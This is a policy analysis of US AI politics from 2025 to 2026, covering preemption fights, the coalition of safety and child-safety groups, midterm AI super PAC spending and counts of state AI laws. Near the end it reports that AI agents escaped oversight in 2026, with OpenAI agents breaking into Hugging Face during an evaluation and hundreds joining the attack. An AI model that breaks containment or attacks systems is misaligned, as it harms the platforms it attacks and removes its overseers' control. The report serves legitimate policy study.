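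Administration officials presented the order as sparing child-safety laws. Casey Mock, a technology-policy lecturer at Duke University who opposes the order, disputes this in NEPC's *Tomorrow's Mess*. He points out that the order exempts child safety only in the section on what the administration would recommend to Congress, and does not protect those laws from lawsuits or their states from losing broadband money. After talking to governors' offices, Mock concluded that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was deliberately misleading Republican governors about this. The moral advocacy groups had seen a similar exemption in June, so they had reason to read the new one closely.

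The order did not deter the states. The day before Trump signed it, 42 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to AI companies demanding more safety testing of chatbots and procedures for recalling them. Mock cites a survey in which Trump voters opposed overriding state laws by 43% to 25%, with about a third undecided.

Leicht thought the order's real purpose was to push Congress into acting, since members could otherwise let the states regulate AI. In March 2026 the White House followed with a framework for a federal law that would replace state AI rules and offer some protections, including for children. Congress did not turn it into a bill that could pass.

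### The offer of children's bills

By June, with the midterm elections approaching, White House officials were offering to support children's online safety bills if Congress attached preemption to them. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, they invited the American Principles Project, the Ethics and Public Policy Center, NCOSE and RAINN to discuss the plan. They met separately with companies, reportedly including Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. The officials included Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, and staff from the First Lady's office.

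None of the groups Zweifel-Keegan names is a frontier safety group. The administration was courting the part of the 2025 coalition to which it could make concessions, without having to offer anything on severe risks. Leicht had expected supporters of preemption to seek a partner this way.

Blackburn, who had sunk the 2025 deal, was now the main negotiator in the Senate. Her office wanted the package to include the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised AI copies. It promised that the deal would not contain "blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". That wording would still have let Congress override state laws on frontier models while keeping those on children in place. Blackburn was also running for governor of Tennessee and would have benefited from Trump's endorsement.

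The package never got past negotiations, for reasons that had little to do with loyalty to frontier safety groups. The House and Senate disagreed over whether platforms should have a duty of care. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, warned that many senators were worried about infringing on states' rights. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, saw little time for it in the calendar. NCOSE later opposed the House's children's package because it thought the protections were weak. A stronger children's bill, tied to preemption of frontier laws only, would have been a much harder test of the alliance, but Congress has not yet voted on one.

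### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Another trade offered frontier safety groups much of what they wanted. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company might evade oversight. It defines catastrophic risk much as Utah's failed bill did. Companies that broke the rules could owe up to $1 million a day.

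In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that laws on how people use or deploy AI would survive. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal, along with their standards on transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection, and that state attorneys general could still enforce those standards.

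Safety groups differed in how much of the draft they praised, but they agreed in opposing preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it because of preemption. Brad Carson of ARI called preemption a "generational mistake", and his organisation had already begun an advertising campaign in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil-society and labour groups also objected, but called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action.

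One reason Steinhauser gave for rejecting the draft was that states had already done far more than it would on child safety and consumer protection, his allies' cause. This is the clearest public case of a frontier safety group turning down frontier rules partly for its allies' sake. ARI, which works on a wider range of AI issues, paid for advertisements against a Democrat who was trying to regulate frontier developers because of its commitment to the coalition, and may have lost an ally in the House as a result.

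Self-interest could explain much of the safety groups' refusal, however. The draft's preemption covered the development of models, so most state laws on children's chatbots would probably have survived, although critics thought the clause would reach further in practice. It would certainly have stopped new state rules on frontier developers, which safety groups had been winning. In exchange, those groups would mainly have received a national version of what three large states already required. A safety group with no allies might have refused the same terms.

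By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither this draft nor any other law overriding state AI laws. The coalition had by then blocked preemption for about 18 months, through every change in the terms offered.

### The letter of September 2026

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals asked Thune and Schumer for frontier rules. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), calls the risks from the most advanced AI "catastrophic and plausibly existential". It cites incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, as well as the accounts of several whistleblowers.

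The signatories made three demands. Congress should let the government set mandatory safety standards for advanced AI, instead of leaving companies to write their own. Independent evaluators should examine models and how they are developed, and companies should not be able to opt out. Federal rules should be a floor, so that states could go further. They mentioned further rules on children's chatbots only among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention", not as part of the minimum they would accept.

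The table compares the signers of this letter with the signers of the letter against the moratorium. The June 2025 column gives examples, and the September 2026 column is nearly complete.

| Kind of organisation | Against the moratorium, June 2025 | For frontier rules, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy and frontier safety | ARI, Encode, Future of Life Institute | The same three, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Secure AI Project, Alliance for Secure AI, FAR.AI, Humans in Control |
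| Child safety and youth | Common Sense Media, Thorn, ParentsTogether Action and dozens more | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us |
| Anti-pornography and anti-trafficking | NCOSE, Enough Is Enough, Porn Free Colorado, Shared Hope International | None |
| Religious and family policy | Institute for Family Studies, Center for Arizona Policy, Center for Family and Human Rights | Institute for Family Studies |
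| Unions | American Federation of Teachers, International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers | None |
| Consumer, government-reform and liberal groups | Consumer Reports, Issue One, NAACP | Consumer Reports, Issue One, Public Citizen and six others |

Fewer than one in ten of the organisations that opposed the moratorium signed the request for frontier rules. That is roughly what Leicht would have predicted, but the others did not necessarily refuse to sign. The request, which had 20 signatures, may have gone to fewer people than the letter against the moratorium, which had 130. Its organisers were reacting to that summer's incidents and may have had little time to collect names. Many of the missing groups are also small charities devoted to fighting trafficking or to one child's memory, with an obvious interest in state laws on children but no particular expertise in auditing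 AI models.

The absence of the larger conservative groups is more telling. NCOSE, the Family Policy Alliance and the American Principles Project sit on the policy council of the Alliance for a Better Future, but of the council's members only the Institute for Family Studies signed. In May, Bannon and other Trump allies wrote to the president in support of tests for powerful models, but they did so mainly as individuals. Frontier safety groups therefore have individual conservative allies, but few conservative organisations will publicly back binding rules in Congress.

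Leicht argued in *The Night Before Preemption* that safety groups would lose influence within their coalition as AI became a bigger political issue. The September letter suggests a different outcome. Frontier safety groups set the agenda and child safety came second, but the coalition was much smaller. These groups may have had to choose between leading a small coalition and having less influence in a large one.

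### Looking for costlier commitments

Signing a letter is quick and commits an organisation to very little. Cohen and colleagues found that letters from varied groups can still help a bill, so the September letter may have some effect on senators. The letter is weaker evidence of what Common Sense Media would do if senators offered it a strong law on children's chatbots that left out frontier models.

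Two of the signatories did take some risk. In May, Common Sense Media had launched its Youth AI Safety Institute with money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, among others. Four months later it signed a statement that America's AI labs "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The Institute for Family Studies, which usually works with conservative groups, joined Public Citizen and Demand Progress in calling for measures that went well beyond the voluntary reviews Trump had ordered in June.

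ParentsRISE! went further in one respect when it defied the White House to back Utah's HB 286, which dealt mostly with catastrophic risk. But the bill also protected children, so the parents gave up nothing by backing it.

A stronger sign would be a moral advocacy group that withheld support for a children's bill until legislators added frontier rules, or one that spent its own money on a bill with nothing in it for children. There is no public record of either. When the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act and three other bills in August, supporters did not try to make their backing conditional on rules for frontier models. It is unclear whether frontier safety groups asked them to. If they didn't, the supporters' inaction doesn't show that they would have refused, but frontier safety groups would be unwise to count on their help.

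Leicht's distinction between blocking and passing therefore holds up well for Congress. The allies defeated or outlasted every federal attempt at preemption but have not passed any federal rule on frontier models. He gave too little weight to the states, which had already used the power the allies protected to pass frontier laws.

### AI money in the midterms

Leicht also feared that industry super PACs would make associating with frontier safety groups so risky that legislators, and then moral advocacy groups, would avoid them. The 2026 midterms were the first election that could test this prediction.

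AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a national rulebook to override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Public First, which wanted stronger safeguards, had significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave its millions to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that none of the money was spent on elections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself.

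The two networks fought mainly over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the state's frontier law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Together they put over a quarter of all AI super PAC spending into that Democratic primary. In November 2025 Leicht had called the attack on Bores "somewhat puzzling" because it gave him free national coverage, and had predicted that the rival PACs would use up their money fighting each other.

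Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent. The defeat might have discouraged other legislators from regulating frontier models, but New York's frontier law survived. Three months after losing, Bores signed the September letter alongside the organisations that the money should have deterred.

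After the primaries the networks became more cautious. Shortly before polling day, Sledge analysed federal election records and found that the networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The cryptocurrency industry has used a similar method for years. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) describes it as backing candidates who were going to win anyway, to reward friends and improve the PAC's record.

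Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. That was the most the network spent on any competitive race in November. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The network had started with about $100 million and finished with a little over $20 million. In October, Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

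Not all of this reflects on AI. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, and a Republican who lost in such a year might have lost even without AI companies' support. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, so Public First did poorly there too. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the industries' side lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called, but that figure combines AI and cryptocurrency, and cryptocurrency groups accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million.

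Campaign money does not seem to have isolated frontier safety groups in public. Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies all joined them in September, during the campaign. Doug Fiefia won his Republican primary in Utah after taking a donation from Encode. Leicht imagined congressional staff quietly dropping safety groups from their meetings because a lobbyist had mentioned Leading the Future. Outsiders would not know if that had happened. The network will find it harder to apply that kind of pressure with $20 million left and a poor record in close races.

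From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president. In Lorenz's data, varied coalitions had more influence over committees under divided government, when a bill has to satisfy a wider range of people, though he noted that divided government also makes the status quo easier to defend. Democrats will need Republican votes to end Senate debate on any frontier bill and Trump's signature to make it law. Religious, family-policy and anti-pornography groups were the allies who helped most with Republicans in 2025, but only one of them has so far asked the Senate for binding rules on frontier AI.

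## Which AI risks get lawmakers' attention

Moral advocacy groups can affect rules for frontier AI without lobbying on them. Legislators have limited time for AI, and a campaign about deepfakes or children's chatbots might use it up. Or the campaign might get legislators used to regulating AI companies, which would make the next bill easier to pass.

The first of these effects, crowding out, is easy to confuse with a falling share. Suppose state legislators introduce 20 deepfake bills and 5 bills on frontier models one year, then 200 and 20 a few years later. Frontier bills have fallen from 20% of the combined total to 9%, but there are four times as many of them. The deepfake bills crowded them out only if legislators would otherwise have introduced more than 20. If legislators would have introduced fewer, the deepfake bills increased the number of frontier bills. Nobody can observe what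 would have happened, so the evidence has to come from timing, differences between states, and experiments.

### State bills and laws

State legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a page by MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 634 bills and 99 new laws in 2024, then 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025. Nearly half of the 2025 laws (67) were about deepfakes.

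Deepfake bills were both numerous and unusually likely to pass. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025), published that summer, found that governors had signed 68 of 301 deepfake bills, or 23%. (The year-end count has one fewer.) At most about 6% of the other AI bills had become law. Bills on state governments' own use of AI passed almost as often as deepfake bills (13 of 64), but health care bills passed less often (9 of 83).

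Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, sorted 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 by subject. The table gives some of the categories.

| Subject | Laws | States |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 82 | 38 |
| Budgets and funding | 43 | 28 |
| High-risk automated decisions and discrimination | 24 | 13 |
| Transparency, including frontier developers' safety plans | 19 | 10 |
| Contracts, likeness and ownership | 17 | 8 |
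| Chatbots | 10 | 8 |
| Data privacy | 5 | 5 |

Only 33 of the 276 laws (12%) put specific duties on companies that develop or deploy AI. Hayden wrote the memo for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes broad preemption, and wanted to show that state laws are modest and consistent. That could affect how the memo describes the laws, but it is less likely to affect the ranking, since MultiState also ranks deepfakes first.

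Exact numbers are much less reliable. MultiState counted 301 deepfake bills in 2025, while CAID, another tracker of state bills, counted 125. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* found 64, even though its category also includes facial recognition and voiceprints. The trackers use different definitions of an AI bill and different rules for classifying bills that cover several subjects. Hayden's total is also hard to reconcile with MultiState's. If both were right, states would have passed only 15 deepfake laws in 2023 and 2024 together, yet NYU's Center on Technology Policy's *The State of State Technology Policy* (2024) lists sexual imagery and political deepfakes among the main subjects of that year's AI laws. Comparing subjects within one tracker is safer than comparing trackers.

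Frontier models have consistently received a small share of lawmakers' attention. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) looked at 210 bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. Frontier and foundation models accounted for 2.9% of them, chatbots for 3.8%, and a separate "AI safety" category for 5.4%. Government use was the largest category, at 14.6%.

### Where chatbot laws and frontier laws passed

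Companion chatbots became the most active subject of state AI legislation in 2026. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on them and had enacted 14 by 1 July, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Only California and New York had passed such laws in 2025. The total number of AI laws enacted by 1 July fell slightly, from 121 in 2025 to 109 in 2026.

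Frontier AI laws spread much more slowly than deepfake and chatbot laws, but they went from none in 2024 to three by 2026. California and New York adopted theirs in 2025, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) lists Illinois as the third. The Illinois law goes further than the other two by requiring yearly outside audits. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections from the California and New York model. Attention to deepfakes and chatbots could still have kept the number of frontier laws down, but it did not cause a decline.

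Where the laws passed gives some evidence on the carrying-along theory. California and New York passed the first companion chatbot laws and the first frontier laws in the same year. One kind of law may have helped the other pass, or both legislatures may just regulate technology a lot. The 2026 laws are more useful for telling these explanations apart. Of the 14 states that regulated chatbots, eight had Republican governors and legislatures, and none of those eight passed a frontier law. A legislature can therefore accept rules on chatbots without going on to regulate frontier models, at least within the same session.

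Child safety did not obviously crowd out frontier AI laws, since the White House opposed those laws. In his December 2025 order, Trump promised not to seek to override state laws on child safety and certain other subjects, though campaigners doubted the promise. Brennen thinks the order may have steered states towards child safety and data centres, but cautions that both would have drawn attention anyway. In Utah, where one legislator had introduced both a frontier bill and a chatbot bill, the administration attacked only the frontier bill.

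Federal pressure against state AI laws seems to have had the opposite effect in some Democratic states. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) judged that the attempt at a federal moratorium "appears to have kick-started" several efforts at strong AI regulation, including New York's frontier law. If so, the fight over preemption did more to advance frontier rules than any child-safety bill.

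### What federal documents mention

Most of the state trackers sort bills by topic, which doesn't show much about the risks each bill addresses. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines which risks are covered in 684 federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, including bills that never passed. The documents come from AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document's coverage of 24 risks. A score of 1 meant no mention, 2 a brief mention, and 3 a clear account of measures against the risk, typically a paragraph or more.

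| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Companies or countries racing each other | 251 (37%) | 41 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| Overreliance, including emotional dependence | 82 (12%) | 24 |
| Toxic content, including child abuse material and harmful advice | 38 (6%) | 17 |
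| AI pursuing its own goals against people's wishes | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 |
| Several AI agents interacting | 9 (1%) | 1 |

Federal documents are quite unlike state laws. Toxic content, the category closest to what moral advocates say chatbots do to children, appears exactly as often as loss of control to an AI with its own goals, and both appear far less often than computer security. Toxic content gets detailed treatment more often, in 17 documents compared with 10 for loss of control, but these numbers are so small that the gap could come from a few bills. Sexual deepfakes belong to a category on fraud and manipulation, whose total is either 160 or 112 because the paper's appendix swaps the descriptions of that category and the one on cyberattacks and weapons.

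The scoring has other weaknesses. Before using Claude, the project compared five AI models with six human reviewers, but on only six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the wider mapping, warns that the AI ratings tend to find coverage of a risk where a document merely uses the language of governance, which could inflate the vaguer categories. The count also gives a major executive order the same weight as a narrow bill, and it leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. None of this is likely to overturn a gap as large as the one between 332 and 38, but it makes the order of the lower rows unreliable.

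### Common harms that few laws address

Few laws address many of the AI harms that people already face. Brookings' *Addressing overlooked AI harms beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) concentrates on algorithmic discrimination. Landlords' screening software has rejected tenants over dropped criminal charges, or because it confused them with someone else. Lenders and employers use similar tools. Applicants usually never learn why they were rejected, so committees have no one like Elliston Berry to hear from. Brookings attributes the Take It Down Act's success largely to the harm being visible, emotional and easy to explain.

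State legislators considered dozens of comprehensive bills to regulate AI discrimination in 2025, and all of them failed, according to Brennen and colleagues. In 2026 Colorado, which had passed the broadest such law, cut it back heavily. Brennen and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programmes. The bills also put costs on a very wide range of employers, landlords and insurers. Neither explanation supports the theory that deepfakes crowded these bills out.

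Only 36 of the 684 federal documents mention inequality or worse employment, and just seven propose detailed measures. Sixteen mention the devaluation of human work and creativity, but none covers it in detail. Fraud gets more attention, but only a fifth of the federal documents on fraud mention finance, which a panel of 272 experts rated extremely vulnerable to it.

General laws cover some risks that AI laws do not. Discrimination in hiring is illegal whether a person or a program does it, as Hayden notes, and banks already have strict rules against fraud. The Brookings answer would be that a general ban does little for an applicant who cannot find out that software made the decision. States have also filled some federal gaps. By July 2026 they had passed 28 laws on data centres that year, many of them about electricity costs and oversight, and at least six restricting health insurers' use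 of AI. Neither subject needed a moral advocacy group to promote it. Narrow bills about familiar complaints seem to pass in both Republican and Democratic states, but it is harder to write such a bill about frontier models.

### Who testified in 2023 and 2024

The Senate's early AI hearings show the agenda before moral advocates had much part in it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach's appendix classes eight as technology industry, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Three more were partly in the industry, and two had left it. The other eight were academics, news-media executives and New Hampshire's secretary of state. No witness came from a child-safety, anti-pornography,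 religious or privacy group.

Leach grouped passages of testimony by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up:

- AI will bring enormous benefits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also warns of extinction, put the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.
- AI is inevitable. Cory Booker told one hearing that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle.
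- AI should serve American values and keep the country ahead of China.

In Leach's account, promises of future benefits drew attention away from present harms, such as scams against older people.

Lawmakers did hear about severe risks. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, testified before a subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he dismissed a pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen."

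Leach looks for shared assumptions that favor industry and does not count mentions, so the study cannot show which risks came up most. Leach also believes that AI models only copy patterns and that talk of their potential is mostly hype, a view that later progress has made hard to defend. The study's witness list does not depend on that view, and it is the most useful part for judging whether child safety crowds out frontier risk. Prominent scientists and company chiefs testified about frontier risk before a sympathetic chairman two years before bereaved parents testified about chatbots. That Congress still passed no frontier law, though Brookings counted more than 150 AI bills introduced in it. Competition from the parents therefore cannot explain why the frontier bills failed.

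### Experiments on distraction

Among researchers, the argument about distraction has usually run the other way, with critics of frontier safety groups complaining that talk of extinction takes attention from harms AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in all, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with.

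This is good evidence that people do not have a fixed amount of worry about AI. If one fear does not displace another, a campaign about chatbots may not displace fear of losing control of AI either. But the study's main conclusions are about whether extinction headlines reduce concern about present harms, while the worry about moral advocacy groups is that a vivid, present harm will make a distant one seem less urgent. These effects may differ. Someone already anxious about deepfakes has little reason to worry less about them after reading about extinction, but someone vaguely uneasy about AI might well focus on deepfakes after a campaign about them, and consider the problem solved when a law passes.

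A direct test would show some people a campaign about sexual deepfakes or suicidal teenagers, then ask them about loss of control. A second version would also tell them that Congress had just passed a law on the subject, since relief at the new law may reduce public pressure more than distraction does. No experiment of the second kind appears to exist. Even a clear result would not cover legislators, who have to choose among issues because a committee has time to mark up only so many bills before the recess.

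Polls that rank concerns have a related limitation. Extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll, but a legislator cannot tell from that ranking how many people are worried about it. The Alliance for a Better Future's poll measured concern about AI's development but did not separate one danger from another. It would help to ask similar samples the same ranking question before and after an event that frightened people, and such an event occurred in the summer of 2026.

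### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The developers had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the independent evaluator METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack. Only nine federal documents in Hung and colleagues' collection had mentioned the risk of several AI agents interacting. That autumn, staff resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI and publicly criticized how the companies handled safety.

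Officials responded within weeks. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reports that state attorneys general asked Congress for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols" in a letter of 24 September. (Despite its title, the article lists 24 states, plus the District of Columbia and American Samoa.) They wanted federal oversight of safety testing and international cooperation to pace AI's advance. They cited the Hugging Face reports, and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, said that agents "breaking containment have shocked the nation". Eight days earlier, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) had reported that members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI's development, though perhaps not quickly. The coalition letter asking the Senate for binding frontier rules came out the same day.

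These appeals came straight after the break-in involving frontier models, and their signatories cited it as a reason. That is about as strong as evidence of cause gets in politics, and it supports the rival to both theories, that frontier risk rose on the agenda because frontier models did something alarming, whatever the moral advocacy groups were doing at the time. Comparing the months before and after the break-in shows how far the change went.

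| | Before July 2026 | From July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | 42 demand safer chatbots, December 2025 | 24 ask Congress for frontier rules, September |
| State frontier laws | California and New York enacted, Illinois passed by legislators | No fourth state by late October |
| Frontier rules in Congress | Draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan, June | Appeals from states and campaigners, no law |
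| Children's bills in Congress | KIDS Act passes the House, June | Senate committee approves KOSA and three AI bills, August |

The break-in increased demand for federal action, but most of the actual rules came before it. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reported early in the year that state policymakers had "doubled down on scrutiny" of frontier models. Illinois legislators had passed their audit requirement by the start of July, and the White House had already begun to restrict or delay the release of the most advanced models on national-security grounds.

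The children's bills kept moving through the Senate that August despite the news about frontier AI. In California, bills on the two subjects again passed together. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and on independent audits by mid-September.

The first row of the table suggests that chatbots still unite more officials than frontier models do. Officials from both parties signed the December letter, while most of the September signatories were Democrats. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier letter went to companies and the later one asked Congress for a law, which is a larger commitment. There are 56 such offices, counting the District of Columbia and the territories, so at least 12 must have signed both letters. An office that has spent a year on chatbot complaints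 has lawyers who know the companies and a reason to follow the news about them. This is the most plausible way that child-safety work could have drawn officials' attention to frontier risk, although the September signatories don't credit it in their letter.

### What the 2027 sessions could show

The state counts for 2026 can show very little about the break-in's effect, because most legislatures had adjourned by July. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, a release from a technology trade association, expects states to stay active in 2027. Those sessions will be the first to open after the incidents.

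They will also allow a fairer comparison, since every state will have seen the same news but only some have passed chatbot laws. If frontier bills rise about equally everywhere, the incidents would be the likely cause. A larger rise in states that already regulate chatbots, particularly the eight Republican ones, would suggest that work on child safety had led lawmakers to take up frontier risk. A smaller rise there would be the first real sign that child safety was crowding out frontier risk.

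Even that comparison would have gaps. States that passed chatbot laws may have been more worried about AI from the start, and a new federal law or lawsuit could discourage frontier bills in some states more than others. A researcher could partly correct for this by comparing each state with its own record before 2026. The trackers would also have to use the same definition of a frontier bill, because there are so few that classifying a handful differently would reverse the result.
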